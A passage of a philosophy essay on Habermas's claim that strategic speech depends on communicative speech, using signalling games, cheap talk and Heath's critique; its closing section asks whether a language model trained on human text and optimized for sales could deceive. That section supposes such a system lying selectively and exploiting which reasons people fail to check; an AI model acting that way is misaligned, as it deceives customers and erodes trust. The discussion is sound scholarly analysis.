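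If the villagers instead say "yes" or "no" regardless of the state of the well, the traveller learns nothing by asking. Old people who had learned the words elsewhere might still know what they meant, but children in the village couldn't learn which word is which, because the villagers' use of the words has no connection with anything. The modest reading of Habermas's claim is therefore right about this village.

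The philosopher C. A. J. Coady makes a more general argument of this kind. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, a review of his book on testimony, he tries to show that a public language is possible only if testimony is reliable. He took David Hume to hold that people must confirm others' reports by their own perception, and objected that this would undermine the possibility of communication. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* replies that Coady interprets Hume inadequately and that Hume's view of testimony is better than Coady's.

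The village example supports Coady up to a point. To check what her neighbours say about the well, a woman must already know that they are talking about it, and she couldn't know this if their words had never had anything to do with it. But once she knows what the words mean, she can check every report for herself, as Hume, on Coady's reading, would require.

Villagers could also lie most of the time without their words becoming useless. Suppose a goat has strayed into one of six fields, each equally likely. The villagers tell the truth about it 40% of the time, and otherwise name one of the five wrong fields at random. If a villager names the east field, the chance that the goat is there rises from about 17% to 40%, and the chance for each of the other fields falls to 12%, so the owner should look in the east field first.

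But a listener who knows only how often a speaker uses a word for each thing can't tell a lie from an unusual meaning. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum post, gives the example of a speaker who says "dog" while pointing to a dog 80% of the time and to a tree 20% of the time. A child might conclude that "dog" means *dog* and that the speaker lies 20% of the time, or that the word means an 80% probability of a dog and a 20% probability of a tree. If the meaning of a signal is just the way it changes a hearer's expectations, the second conclusion seems right. To think of the speaker as a liar, the child also needs the idea that he presents himself as believing something he does not believe.

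Davidson includes this idea in his account of assertion (pp. 99–101). Anyone who asserts something, honestly or not, presents himself as believing it. Davidson adds that no convention could mark the sincere cases, since every liar would use the mark. The German logician Gottlob Frege had invented a written sign for assertion, and Davidson explains why a spoken one wouldn't help. He imagines an actor whose part requires him to shout "Fire!" as convincingly as he can, and who then sees a real fire and tries to warn the audience. If there were a spoken sign for assertion, the actor would already have been using it in the play. For the same reason, our villagers couldn't reform their speech by agreeing on a word for "this time I mean it". They would have to penalize lying, for instance by fining people who were caught.

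### What an interpreter has to assume

Davidson is better known for another argument about what communication requires, presented in "Radical Interpretation" (1973). He imagined an interpreter who meets speakers of an unknown language and has only their behaviour and surroundings to go on. She notices that they hold a certain sentence true when it is raining near them and not otherwise, so she supposes it means that it is raining. But it could also mean that the sun is shining, if these people regularly mistook rain for sunshine. If they could be wrong about nearly everything, she could give their sentences any meaning she liked. Davidson concluded that she has to take most of their beliefs to be true, as far as she can judge. He thought this was a requirement of interpretation rather than an act of generosity, because without it she couldn't find out that they believed or meant anything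 at all.

*Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* reports that Coady drew on Davidson and Wittgenstein to argue that communication is possible only if a good many beliefs are true. But people with true beliefs can still say false things. A horse dealer may know which of his horses are lame and tell every customer that those horses are sound. To conclude that testimony is reliable, Coady needs a further argument connecting what people believe to what they say.

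The dealer's speech can't be entirely unreliable, however, since the interpreter has to find out which sentences he holds true. If he and everyone else called every horse "sound", she could not tell whether the word meant *sound*, *for sale* or just *horse*. Sincere assertions would be the easiest evidence, but Davidson says in the same paper that they are not the only kind. Lies, commands and stories can also show what a speaker holds true, if the interpreter recognises them as such.

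The interpreter might, for example, hear the dealer tell his stable boy to saddle a sound horse for the dealer's own use, and notice that the boy never brings one that limps. The dealer uses the word properly with the boy because he doesn't want to be thrown, and the boy brings the right horse because the dealer slaps him if he doesn't. The interpreter can learn what "sound" means from these orders and then work out that the dealer is lying to his customers. The dealer has never sought anyone's free acceptance on the strength of reasons.

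When Davidson says that an interpreter must find a great deal of *agreement* between herself and the people she interprets, he means that they must share many beliefs. Like the carpenters' agreement about lengths, this agreement is already in place, and nobody has to aim at it. Habermas grants much the same to strategic speakers when he says on page 332 that each presumes that the others, as far as they decide rationally, act on beliefs they hold true. So Davidson's argument gives Habermas no reason to think that strategic speakers depend on people who seek agreement.

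Davidson also rejects the idea that one particular use of a sentence gives it its meaning (pp. 102–107). "Eat your aubergines" means the same whether a mother says it to get her child to eat them, as a joke, or to a contrary child in the hope that he will leave some for her. Davidson calls this the "autonomy of meaning". He thinks that speakers always have some purpose beyond language, such as informing, impressing or amusing someone, and that words with the same literal meaning can serve any such purpose.

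Davidson's argument does not refute Habermas, because Davidson was arguing against philosophers who held that a convention links a sentence to its standard use, whereas Habermas links meaning to the reasons that would make an utterance acceptable. The argument still makes it harder for Habermas to call communicative use the original mode of language. "The mare is sound" means the same whether an honest seller or a swindler says it, so he can't infer from its meaning alone that the honest use came first.

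### How many honest sellers a liar needs

Liars depend on other people's reliability, and in simple cases we can calculate how much of it they need. Suppose half the horses at a market are sound, and buyers can't tell which by looking. A share *h* of the sellers always tell the truth, and the rest call every horse sound. Honest sellers are no more likely than the others to have sound horses.

If there are 600 horses, each with its own seller, and a third of the sellers are honest, the 200 honest sellers call 100 horses sound and 100 lame. The other 400 sellers call all their horses sound, though 200 are lame. So 300 of the 500 horses called sound really are sound, and buyers should be 60% confident when they hear a horse called sound.

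The calculation works in the same way for any share of honest sellers. Sound horses make up half the market, and all their sellers call them sound. Lame horses whose sellers call them sound make up (1 − *h*)/2 of the market. After hearing "sound", a buyer's confidence should therefore be

½ ÷ (½ + (1 − *h*)/2) = 1/(2 − *h*).

If no seller is honest, the buyer's confidence stays at 50%, where it was before anyone spoke. If all the sellers are honest, it rises to 100%. A buyer who needs to be 60% confident will buy only if *h* is at least one third. If only a quarter of the sellers are honest, her confidence is about 57%, so she doesn't buy. A buyer who needs 80% confidence will buy only if at least three quarters of the sellers are honest. A buyer who needs only 50% would have bought a horse without hearing a word, so the liars gain nothing by lying to him.

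Liars depend on honest sellers to make lies credible, but honest sellers would do better without liars, who make buyers less willing to trust any seller. This supports the upkeep version of the parasitism thesis for deceivers. It is also a good reply to the view that a language could consist entirely of successful deception. If every seller called his lame horses sound, buyers would learn nothing from the word "sound", and no liar could profit from it.

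But, as with Kant's borrowers, the result is the same whether the honest sellers dislike lying, want the same customers next year or fear a fine. The buyer can treat a seller's "sound" as evidence, as she would treat a dark cloud, rather than as a claim that he would defend with reasons if she asked. Habermas describes strategic speech in nearly these terms on pages 332 and 333. Strategic speakers try to get their hearers to draw conclusions, and they don't offer their beliefs to one another as claims to be recognised. He compares them with the opponents in the Cuban missile crisis. An announcement from the Americans would have carried no weight, so they had to show that they were serious by firing a shot across the bows of the Soviet ships.

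Habermas can point out that the people at the market already know what "sound" means, and ask where they learned it. They could all have learned it as the stable boy did, by being given orders and slapped for getting the wrong horse. They could have learned other words from adults who wanted things fetched, and from sellers who told the truth for fear of a fine. Everyone would then use words reliably enough for children to learn them, though nobody had ever sought another person's free acceptance. Perhaps no real community could last long like this, but the description does not seem contradictory. If it isn't, communicative use is not conceptually prior to strategic use.

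Habermas might deny that these people always act strategically when they speak. His weak form of communicative action covers imperatives and announcements of intention that appeal to no norm (pp. 333–334). He could say that the dealer who tells the boy which horse he wants, and means it, is using language communicatively in this sense. The village would then not be a counterexample, but only because Habermas would be counting honest speech as communicative even between people who don't care about each other's agreement. A seller who, fearing a fine, admits that his horse is lame might then count as speaking communicatively too.

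## Rational choice: can self-interest explain meaning and commitment?

At the horse market, sellers who told the truth only for fear of a fine did as much to keep the word "sound" informative as sellers who disliked lying. Rational choice theorists would expect this, because they explain what people do by supposing that each person does whatever best serves his own ends, given what he believes. Game theory is the part of their work that covers cases where people's results depend on one another's choices. On their view, speaking is a way of getting things done, like paying, lifting or threatening, and whether speakers are reliable depends on whether they and their hearers want the same thing. Habermas may then be right that deceivers need honest speakers, but those speakers need not be seeking anyone's free acceptance. What he calls the priority of communicative use would at most be a fact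 about common interests.

The philosopher Joseph Heath remarked in *Is Language a Game?* (1996) that game theory had revived the temptation to apply formal models of action to every domain of social life. To account for language, such models must explain how a sound or mark comes to mean something and why people so often keep their word, without assuming that the players can already talk.

### Grice and the hearer's confidence

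Paul Grice began with individual speakers rather than with a language. In "Meaning" (1957), he imagines a man showing Mr X either a photograph of Mr Y being unduly familiar with Mrs X or his own drawing of the same scene. The photograph would have informed Mr X just as well if he had found it on the floor. The drawing informs him only if he sees that the man drew it to tell him something, since it might otherwise be a doodle. Grice concluded that the man means something by the drawing but not by showing the photograph.

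On Grice's analysis, a speaker means something by an utterance if he intends to produce a belief in a hearer, intends the hearer to recognise this intention, and intends that recognition to be part of the hearer's reason for the belief. With an order, he intends to produce an action instead. Strawson's demand for openness amended this analysis.

This account is entirely purposive. It describes meaning in terms of an effect the speaker wants and how he hopes to get it, without reference to a shared language. That makes it attractive to anyone who wants to explain language by something simpler. Grice hoped to explain what a word means by what people in a group commonly use it to get across.

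The account is weakest in explaining why the hearer should believe the speaker. Mr X learns from the drawing that the man wants him to believe something, but a man who hoped to break up the marriage would want him to believe it whether or not it was true. Recognising the intention helps Mr X only if he already assumes that the man knows the facts and isn't trying to deceive him. In Grice's later work on conversation, hearers make this assumption because they take speakers to be cooperating with them and so not saying what they believe to be false. *Game theory, cheap talk and post‐truth politics* accordingly places Grice with Searle and Habermas, against David Lewis and the game theorists, in a dispute about why people in a linguistic community tell the truth. To explain meaning by self-interest alone, one would have to say where the hearer's confidence comes from, as Lewis tried to do.

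### One lantern or two

Lewis, an American philosopher, published *Convention* in 1969. His teacher W. V. Quine had doubted that language could rest on convention, since people would already have needed words to agree on what their first words meant. Lewis answered that conventions don't need agreements. Suppose a telephone call is cut off and both people want to be reconnected. If both ring back, they get the engaged tone, and if both wait, nothing happens. It doesn't matter who rings, provided that only one does. If the original caller usually rings back in their town, each has a reason to expect this and act accordingly. For Lewis, a convention is roughly a regularity that people keep to because they expect others to. Each prefers to keep to it as long as the others do, and some other regularity would have served as well.

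He treated signals in the same way. In one of his examples, the sexton of a Boston church signals to Paul Revere by hanging one lantern if the British are coming by land and two if by sea. Suppose, to simplify, that the two routes are equally likely. The sexton sees which one the troops take. Revere sees only the lanterns, and then rides either inland or along the coast to warn people. He and the sexton each get a payoff of 1 if he rides the right way and 0 if he rides the wrong way.

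The sexton has four possible plans, since he can follow the code, reverse it, or hang the same number of lanterns whatever he sees. Revere has four as well. Their average payoffs are these:

| | Revere follows the code | Revere reverses the code | Revere always rides inland | Revere always rides to the coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton hangs one for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sexton hangs two for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
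| Sexton always hangs one | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sexton always hangs two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When either man ignores the lanterns, Revere goes the right way half the time by luck, so each of them averages 0.5. When both follow the code, he always goes the right way. Neither man could then do better by changing his plan alone, so game theorists call this an equilibrium. Reversing the code gives another equilibrium, in which two lanterns mean "by land" instead of "by sea", and nothing about lanterns favours either. So a mark with no meaning of its own can acquire one, and two people can have good reason to keep to it, without a promise, a norm or any concern for each other beyond the shared payoff.

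The game also has an equilibrium in which Revere ignores the lanterns, which game theorists call *babbling*. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere learns nothing by looking, and if Revere never looks, the sexton gains nothing by choosing carefully. *Essay on "Is Language a Game?" by Joseph Heath* (Vesperoni, 2010) counts it as a weakness of Lewis's theory that the game has several equilibria, some of which convey no information. Revere and the sexton would both prefer a working code, but the payoffs don't explain how they arrive at one. They could agree on a code by talking, but that assumes they already share a language.

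Trial and error may be enough to produce a signalling code. In "Learning to Signal" (2009), the philosopher Brian Skyrms and three co-authors studied this game with players who do no reasoning. The sender has an urn for each state, with balls marked for the two signals, and draws a ball to decide which signal to send. The receiver has an urn for each signal, with balls marked for the two acts, and draws a ball to decide how to act. Whenever the act fits the state, each player returns the ball he drew and adds another like it. Skyrms and his colleagues proved that, with probability one, such players end up with a perfect code. This answers Quine's puzzle for simple signals between players who want the same thing.

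### A hostile sexton

Now suppose the sexton has secretly gone over to the British. He gets 1 if Revere rides the wrong way and 0 if he rides the right way, while Revere's payoffs are unchanged. If Revere follows the code, the sexton will reverse it. But if the sexton reliably reversed it, Revere could learn as much from the lanterns as before, just as the traveller learned about the well from villagers who always said the opposite of what they believed. Revere would ride inland on seeing two lanterns, and the sexton would then do better to return to the original code.

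With these incentives, no informative code is stable. Suppose that seeing one lantern made the land route more likely than not. Since the routes start out equally likely, seeing two would have to make the sea route more likely, and Revere would ride accordingly. The sexton would then hang two lanterns whenever the troops went by land and one whenever they went by sea, so one lantern would be a sure sign of the sea route, which contradicts the supposition. In every equilibrium, therefore, the lanterns leave the chances at 50%, and each man averages 0.5. John Wright's review of Heath's *Communicative Action and Rational Choice* states the result as Heath does, saying that once the players' interests conflict, they do better merely to babble at one another, because using terms consistently would reveal what they are going to do.

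Most conversations fall between the cases of the friendly sexton and the hostile one. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982) analysed them as "cheap talk", in which, as *Meaningful Talk* explains, the messages themselves don't affect anyone's payoff. In their model, an informed sender wants the receiver to go somewhat further than the receiver would like, as a builder might want a client to spend a bit more than the job needs. The sender reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The ranges get broader as the two sides' interests move apart, until the sender conveys nothing.

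If some sextons are friends and others enemies, and Revere can't tell which he has, the enemies' deception depends on the friends' honesty, just as the lying sellers at the horse market depended on the honest ones. Lewis's theory thus provides the one-way dependence Habermas wanted, without appealing to reasons, validity claims or free acceptance. But the friends have this priority because they want what Revere wants, and they would behave as the enemies do if they wanted something else.

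### Are honest speakers strategists too?

The friendly sexton is hard to place in Habermas's scheme. He uses signals to influence Revere's decision and so reach his own goal, which is how Habermas describes strategic action, but he hides nothing and would happily explain everything. Steinhoff concludes that communicative action is one kind of strategic action (pp. 20–35). Habermas says that all the types of action he distinguishes have a goal-directed structure. The strategic type "rests content" with orientation to success, while the others add further conditions. Steinhoff argues that since a definition with fewer conditions covers more cases, the strategic type must include the others.

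Habermas would reply that strategic actors coordinate through "egocentric calculations of success", which involves more than having a goal. In Steinhoff's counterexample, a concentration camp commander tells ten prisoners to choose one of their number to die, or he will kill five. One prisoner, who knows that the others would try to save him, lies that he is dying anyway so that they will choose him. He manipulates their decision by calculating how they will respond, but he is not egocentric. Conversely, two brothers who have agreed to murder their sleeping aunt may be sincere with each other when one whispers "Pull the cover away!", and their cooperation is then communicative by Habermas's definition. Habermas can accept both examples, since he never meant to contrast selfishness with altruism, but he then needs another way to distinguish strategic from communicative action.

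His definition offers one, since communicative actors pursue their goals only "under the condition" that they can harmonise their plans. Steinhoff thinks that this condition is either impossible or trivial (p. 24). If it means that people stop pursuing goals when they fail to agree, nobody has ever satisfied it, because a person who is awake always pursues some goal. If it means only that people harmonise their plans, then communicative action is ordinary cooperation, which a clever egoist will often choose. The egoist could tell his partners that he didn't care what became of them and was working with them only because they were all in the same situation.

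Steinhoff's dilemma leaves out the possibility that someone pursues a goal but refuses to reach it in certain ways. A man who wants a fence along a shared boundary may resolve to build it only if his neighbour agrees. If she refuses, he gives up the fence and mows the lawn instead. He has a goal throughout, but he won't build the fence without her agreement, much as a chess player who wants to win won't move a piece while his opponent is out of the room. This refusal distinguishes him from the egoist in the boat, who would drop his partners as soon as he could do without them.

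Whether a rational choice theorist can describe this man depends on which preferences the theorist allows him. Vesperoni explains that an *instrumentally* rational person, the kind economists usually assume, ranks outcomes and values actions only as means to them. If a person also ranks actions for their own sake, he is following what sociologists call a norm. A theorist can always add "doesn't override the neighbour" to the man's preferences and say that he is maximising like everyone else. The theory then fits his behaviour, but self-interest in the usual sense no longer explains it.

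In a note on page 213 of *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas grants that communicative action is always embedded in the participants' goal-directed plans, and that the two attitudes exclude each other only at the same level. He can therefore concede to Steinhoff that the larger plan, such as getting a house built, is goal-directed, and still defend the distinction for the builders' talk. His defence, on pages 217 to 219, is the earlier account of illocutionary aims, which involved the cook and the freely given agreement. Steinhoff's main replies concerned how speakers see their own aims, but the lantern game also tests Habermas's three reasons.

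Habermas argued that an illocutionary aim, unlike a cook's, can't be defined without mentioning language. The sexton's aim in the signalling game, getting Revere onto the right road, is like the cook's. So Habermas is right that the game leaves something out, because the players gain nothing from being understood in itself. But Grice's man with the drawing does want to be understood, so that Mr X will believe him. An aim can therefore refer to an utterance and still be a means to a further result.

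The hearer's freedom to withhold agreement doesn't set speech apart either, because Revere is just as free. The sexton can only hang lanterns, and Revere works out what they show and decides where to ride. Steinhoff adds that nobody can extort trust at gunpoint, but a schemer can win it by hiring people to mug his victim and then coming to the rescue (p. 42). Habermas could reply that this trust would not survive the discovery of the plot, whereas agreement has to survive such discoveries. That is a good test, and it excludes the schemer, but the friendly sexton passes it because Revere can know exactly what the sexton is doing and why, and still follow the lanterns.

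The remaining reason was that speakers meet as members of a shared world, while purposive actors encounter each other "only as objects or opponents". Apel rejected this in a passage that Steinhoff quotes (pp. 44–45), arguing that strategic interaction takes place between subjects even when each is trying to use the other. Lewis's example of a phone call that gets cut off supports Apel. To settle who rings back, each caller has to consider what the other expects him to do, and so has to treat the other as a subject rather than an object.

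Habermas makes a stronger point on page 222 than in the three reasons. He says that a speaker can't intend, in the same speech act, both to reach agreement with someone and to causally influence him. If reasons are causes, as Steinhoff argues, this can't be right as it stands. But wanting someone to believe something is different from wanting him to believe it only if it is true. A doctor who recommends an operation may want her patient's consent only if the operation would help him, while a surgeon with a loan to repay wants it regardless. The friendly sexton is like the doctor, because he wants Revere to think the troops are coming by land only if they are. In the lantern game, having this attitude just means having the same payoffs as the hearer.

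Shared aims also help determine which reasons convince. Habermas held that illocutionary acts rely on reasons that could convince anyone. Steinhoff imagines treasure hunters at sea (p. 41), one of whom says they must risk shipwreck or their rivals will get there first. That is an excellent reason for people who want the treasure, but no reason for a passenger who doesn't. If much everyday agreement is like this, people can weigh one another's reasons in good faith only as far as their interests overlap, which is what the rival view claims.

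### Keeping one's word

Habermas thinks that accepting a speech act creates obligations. On page 223 he says that someone who makes a promise feels bound to keep it. Theorists who start from self-interest have to explain the same conduct without appealing to that feeling. David Hume gave the classic case of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Ben helps Adam on Monday in return for a promise of help on Tuesday. By Tuesday Adam has harvested his own corn, and helping Ben will take him a day's work.

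Suppose that a day's work is a loss of 1 to the helper and a gain of 3 to the man he helps, so each is 2 better off in a year when both help. Suppose also that Ben will never help again if Adam lets him down. Adam saves 1 by staying at home, but he then loses the gains from later years. If the chance that they will still be neighbours at the next harvest is *p* each year, those gains are worth 2*p* + 2*p*² + 2*p*³ + … = 2*p*/(1 − *p*), which is at least 1 when *p* is at least one third. Adam will therefore keep his word if he thinks the chance of another harvest together is at least one in three.

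The promise adds very little to Adam's reasons for helping. If he had said nothing on Monday, and Ben would still have resented his absence, his reasons on Tuesday would be the same. Talking helps the farmers settle on one arrangement among many, such as a whole day's work rather than a morning, but Adam has a reason to keep to it because he will want Ben's help at the next harvest. In the last year before Ben emigrates, it is in Adam's interest to stay at home, and Ben, who can work this out too, has no reason to help him on Monday.

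People cooperate more than the farmers' model predicts. David Sally's "Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas" (1995) reviews more than a hundred experiments in which each person would earn more by not cooperating, whatever the others did. When people met only once, letting them talk first raised cooperation by more than 40 percentage points on average. If they were self-interested in the way the model assumes, talking would have had no effect. The finding fits Habermas's thesis, but it doesn't show that his explanation is right. People who have talked may cooperate because they made promises, because they have come to like one another, or because they would be ashamed not to.

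In "Habermas on Strategic and Communicative Action" (*Political Theory*, 1991), the political scientist James Johnson argued that Habermas has too narrow a picture of strategic action and asserts that speech binds people without showing how. In "Is Talk Really Cheap?" (*American Political Science Review*, 1993), he proposed that critical theorists and game theorists could learn from each other. Game theorists could show how talk helps self-interested people coordinate even when it doesn't directly affect their payoffs, but their models typically have many equilibria, and they could say little about why people settle on one of them.

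Johnson's demand for a mechanism is fair. Habermas proposes the warranty, the speaker's undertaking to give reasons if the hearer asks. But a warranty moves only a hearer who expects the speaker to honour it, and Ben needs some basis for expecting this of Adam in the last year before Ben emigrates. That basis can't be Adam's self-interest. If it is that Adam belongs to a community in which people keep such undertakings, then a norm explains Ben's expectation, and Habermas would have to show that the norm comes from speech.

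The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster compared the assemblies that wrote constitutions at Philadelphia in 1787 and in Paris from 1789, where speakers mixed the two kinds of talk. Drawing on Habermas, he distinguished *arguing*, in which speakers make claims that others should judge on their merits, from *bargaining*, in which they rely on threats and promises. A bargainer's success depends on what he can do to the others, whereas an argument is equally good whether or not the speaker has any power.

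He also showed why selfish people argue. An open appeal to one's own advantage looks bad in an assembly, so a delegate does better to find a general principle that happens to favour him. At Philadelphia, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the large states that if they dissolved the confederation, the small ones would find some foreign ally with more honour and good faith. Five days later he said he had been misunderstood, and had meant only that foreign creditors would then find it in their interest to help the small states. This turned the threat into a prediction, which delegates could discuss as true or false. Elster added that disguising self-interest as principle constrains the delegate who does it. A principle that fits his interests too neatly will convince nobody, so he may have to accept one that gives him less, and once he has used it he can't easily drop it.

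Bedford's retreat is good evidence for the dependence through pretence, since nobody would bother to disguise a threat as an argument in an assembly where arguments had no influence. But the members of the assembly need not be seeking agreement. They need only think less of anyone who threatens openly, or believe that the others do. The hypocrite then depends on a norm against openly pursuing self-interest, which people may uphold for many reasons.

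### What Heath keeps of Habermas

Heath has made the most thorough attempt to answer rational choice theory on its own terms. His 1996 article makes two objections to game-theoretic accounts of language, which Vesperoni sets out. The first is that in Lewis's theory, meaning depends on the payoffs of a particular game. A signal that arose among people who wanted to coordinate would lose its meaning, not just its credibility, if they later met in a situation where they didn't want to. Yet when a known liar says "They went by land", we understand him even though we don't believe him.

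This is a strong objection to treating every conversation as a separate game. It is weaker against Lewis, who went beyond the lantern example. He held that a population uses a language when it has a convention of being truthful in that language, which its members sustain because they have an interest in communicating. Words then get their meaning from the practice as a whole. If Revere knows the sexton is hostile, he learns nothing from the lanterns, but he can still say what they would have meant from a friend.

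The other objection concerns a remedy for babbling that the economist Joseph Farrell proposed in 1993. Suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always rides to the coast. One night the sexton sees the troops march inland and shouts "By land!" Only a sexton who had seen this would gain by being believed, so Revere should believe him, and the babbling ends. Farrell called such an unexpected message a *neologism*, and required that no such message could upset a solution. Heath thinks this requirement is reasonable, but points out that some very simple games have no solution that meets it. He infers that self-interest can't explain communication even among people who already share a language.

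That inference is too quick, since a game without such a solution may only show that the requirement is too strict. But the remedy supports Heath's general suspicion, because Revere has to understand the words "By land". If the sexton had shouted a nonsense syllable, Revere would have learned nothing. *Meaning in Communication Games* (2022) states this assumption explicitly. Where the players already share a language, that language supplies the semantic meanings of the messages, and what the messages convey in use depends on both these meanings and strategy.

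In *Language, Meaning and Games*, Demichelis and Weibull (2008) give the players a fixed correspondence between messages and actions, and a preference not to lie when lying would gain them nothing. With this preference added, only the outcome that is best for everyone is stable over time. Heller, in *Language, meaning, and games*, attributes the result to a discontinuity in these preferences rather than to small costs of lying as such, and doubts that such a discontinuity suits an evolutionary model. Either way, a dislike of lying is a preference about one's own acts, so by Vesperoni's account the players are already following a norm.

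Lewis and Skyrms explain how a signal comes to carry information between players who want the same thing. But the models of bargaining, advice and salesmanship, where self-interest is a more interesting hypothesis, mostly assume that players already know what the words mean. Even the explanation of shared-interest cases is limited, because, as Lewis noticed, one lantern could mean either "The British are coming by land" or "Ride inland". In speech, a hearer can object to the assertion with "No, I saw the boats" and to the order with "You've no business sending me". Revere can't make either objection in Lewis's example, and letting him do so wouldn't change the payoffs.

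According to Wright, Heath accepts Habermas's account of what it is to understand an assertion, along with the speaker's duty to give reasons when challenged. He develops this with the help of the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who defines the content of an assertion by the commitments and entitlements that go with it. Unlike someone signalling with a lantern, a speaker who says that the mare is lame is committed to saying that the mare isn't fit for a long ride, and entitles others to repeat the assertion on her authority.

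Heath (2001) offers an alternative to Habermas's use of speech act theory to explain social order. According to Michael Neblo's (2003) review in *Ethics*, the book defends Habermas's central claim, that speech acts make no sense from a strictly strategic point of view, but does so with results from game theory itself and without the questionable elements in Austin. Heath thus drops the argument from illocution and perlocution. He also drops the scheme of three validity claims, trying instead to collapse truth, rightness and truthfulness into a broader conception of truth.

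Heath departs furthest from Habermas on commitment. Habermas wanted obligations to arise from speech, so that a person who accepts a justified request is bound to act on it. On Wright's summary, Heath replies that to understand "Close the window" a hearer needs to know what it would be for the window to be closed, not whether anyone has a right to ask. Understanding the request therefore does not oblige the hearer to do anything. Heath instead explains people's reliability by their upbringing. Children learn, with the help of sanctions, to put norms before their own advantage, and speaking is one of the activities that norms govern. Vesperoni describes Heath as reversing Habermas's view that people can commit themselves because their language has meaning, since Heath holds that their language has meaning because they can already follow norms.

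Heath continues this approach in later work. *Following the Rules* (Heath 2011) expands rational choice theory to include constraints of duty, so that a person who keeps a promise against his own interest is not irrational. It also treats the psychology behind rule-following as something that language made possible. *Rebooting Discourse Ethics* (Heath 2014) argues that Habermas's later revisions cut the link between moral argument and the analysis of speech acts.

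Heath thus gives Habermas strong support against the view that language is only a means of getting results. If he is right, liars depend on people who follow the norms of assertion, and not the other way round. But on Heath's account those people need only follow rules, and need not seek anyone's agreement. Habermas needs norms that people accept for reasons, so one of Neblo's criticisms is relevant here. Heath claims that upbringing instils only a general readiness to put norms first, and no particular pattern of behaviour. Neblo objects that, according to research in developmental psychology, it instils particular norms as well. Sanctions also enforce these norms, which brings an "element of facticity" into a person's motive for conforming. A child who learns not to lie because her father sends her to bed for it has learned a norm of assertion, but she may follow it all her life without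 ever considering the reasons for it.

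## What the thesis implies for an optimizer trained on human language

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns language from text, whereas even a child who tells the truth only to avoid being sent to bed learned to speak among people who spoke to her. Developers train the model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of human writing, and then usually adjust it by rewarding the replies that people prefer. If they go on to reward it for some further result, such as sales or votes, it becomes a *language-trained optimizer*, a system that learned language from human text and chooses its words by how well they serve a goal.

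Habermas's thesis might seem to limit what such a system could be:

1. The strategic use of language depends on the communicative use.
2. A language model learns its language from people's communicative use.
3. Therefore a language-trained optimizer cannot use language purely strategically, because some orientation toward reaching understanding comes with the language.

Nobody seems to have published this argument explicitly, so it is a reconstruction. It is appealing because it would qualify the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Müller, who quotes the thesis in a discussion of existential risk, explains that the case for such a risk needs this premise, because a superintelligent system that was bound to be ethical would not threaten anyone's existence. If command of human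 language brought a concern for agreement with it, a system that learned to talk from us might be safer than Bostrom's thesis suggests.

Even a sound version of the argument would not refute Bostrom's thesis, though, because Habermas's communicative actors still have goals. The man who wants a fence but builds it only if his neighbour agrees could want a moat instead. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could refuse to take over a steelworks unless the owners consented for good reasons. The argument would still be very reassuring, because it would rule out pursuing strange goals by manipulation.

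The closest published arguments reach a different conclusion. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, accepts something close to the first premise. Following Lewis, Grice and Philip Pettit as he reads them, he holds that uncooperative speech is possible only against a background of regular cooperation. But he infers that present language models make no assertions, because they can't cooperate. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, notes that Habermas never engaged systematically with generative AI and tries to apply his theory to it. He agrees with Habermas that lies work only because speakers rely on shared presuppositions, but he thinks a model has communicative competence only derivatively, through the validity claims that people raised in the texts it learned from. Both philosophers therefore accept that models depend on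 communicative speech, but they think that speech comes from people rather than from the models.

### Depending on someone else's sincerity

The argument is flawed because Premise 1 requires only that communicative use exist somewhere, while the conclusion is that the optimizer itself uses language communicatively. A forger depends on a mint but need not make genuine coins. The inference fails for this reason under every sense of dependence, although we can learn something about the optimizer from each.

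If strategic language use depends on communicative use only for comprehension, the optimizer has to produce words that its hearers understand. If strategic use also depends on pretending to be communicative, the optimizer has to track what hearers accept as reasons as well. A system that sells extended warranties for washing machines will do better with "the pump on this model tends to fail in the third year" than with "the shop earns forty pounds if you say yes". The system can't choose which of these is the better reason, just as the man with the imaginary gold mine couldn't choose what his investors would count as a geological survey.

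This limits the optimizer's ability and gives hearers some protection. A customer can look up the pump. The more competently customers check, the more often the easiest way to sell a warranty will be to say something true, since false claims need false evidence to support them. But this protection depends on the customers' competence, not on any good will in the machine. Training on human text also weakens it, because that text is a vast record of people asking for reasons and being satisfied or dissatisfied with the answers. A system that learned from this record how to justify itself honestly would also learn which justifications people don't check.

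If the dependence concerns how language is learned, premise 2 needs a closer look. Human writing includes advertisements, propaganda and scam emails, so the model learns from strategic use too. The model also doesn't take part in the conversations it learns from. When it learned to predict a quarrel between two neighbours about a driveway, nobody was trying to get it to accept anything. It needed only that people use most words reliably, which is also all a child needs on the modest reading of Habermas's claim about learning.

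Language models challenge Habermas's claim that we can learn to speak only under conditions of communicative action. If a model does speak, it learned to do so without anyone treating it as a partner in reaching understanding, and the claim holds at most for human beings. Habermas could answer, as Monti does on his behalf, that a model only performs like a speaker. This answer saves the claim, but it also removes the reason to think that learning from human text gives a model a speaker's orientation.

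A practice of honest speech can support only a limited number of liars. Steinhoff could say that a liar has no selfish reason to stop, because his one lie won't bring down the practice of promising. A system that talks to millions of people is in a different position. Suppose that half the sellers at the horse market let one system speak for them and it calls every horse sound, while the other sellers are honest. By the earlier calculation, a buyer who hears "sound" should be about 67% confident that the horse is sound, so a buyer who needs 80% won't buy. The system has lost a sale through its own lies, which gives it a reason for restraint that a single swindler lacks.

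That reason concerns only how often the system lies. The system could describe 99 horses truthfully and lie about the hundredth, the one it most needs to sell, and buyers would still be right to trust it in general. Big firms have always had this kind of reason to protect their reputations, and they are still able to deceive people.

Conceptual priority, the strongest sense, helps the argument least. There could be no perjury without sworn testimony, but a witness can still perjure himself at every trial. Similarly, as long as some people use language communicatively, the concept of strategic use allows another speaker to use it strategically all the time.

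### What training keeps and what it changes

A more modest version of the argument is only that models are likely to pick up good faith as a habit. People who write answers to questions about train times mostly try to get them right, so a system that imitates them will mostly try to as well, or seem to. This causal claim is plausible, but whether the habit survives depends on what developers do next.

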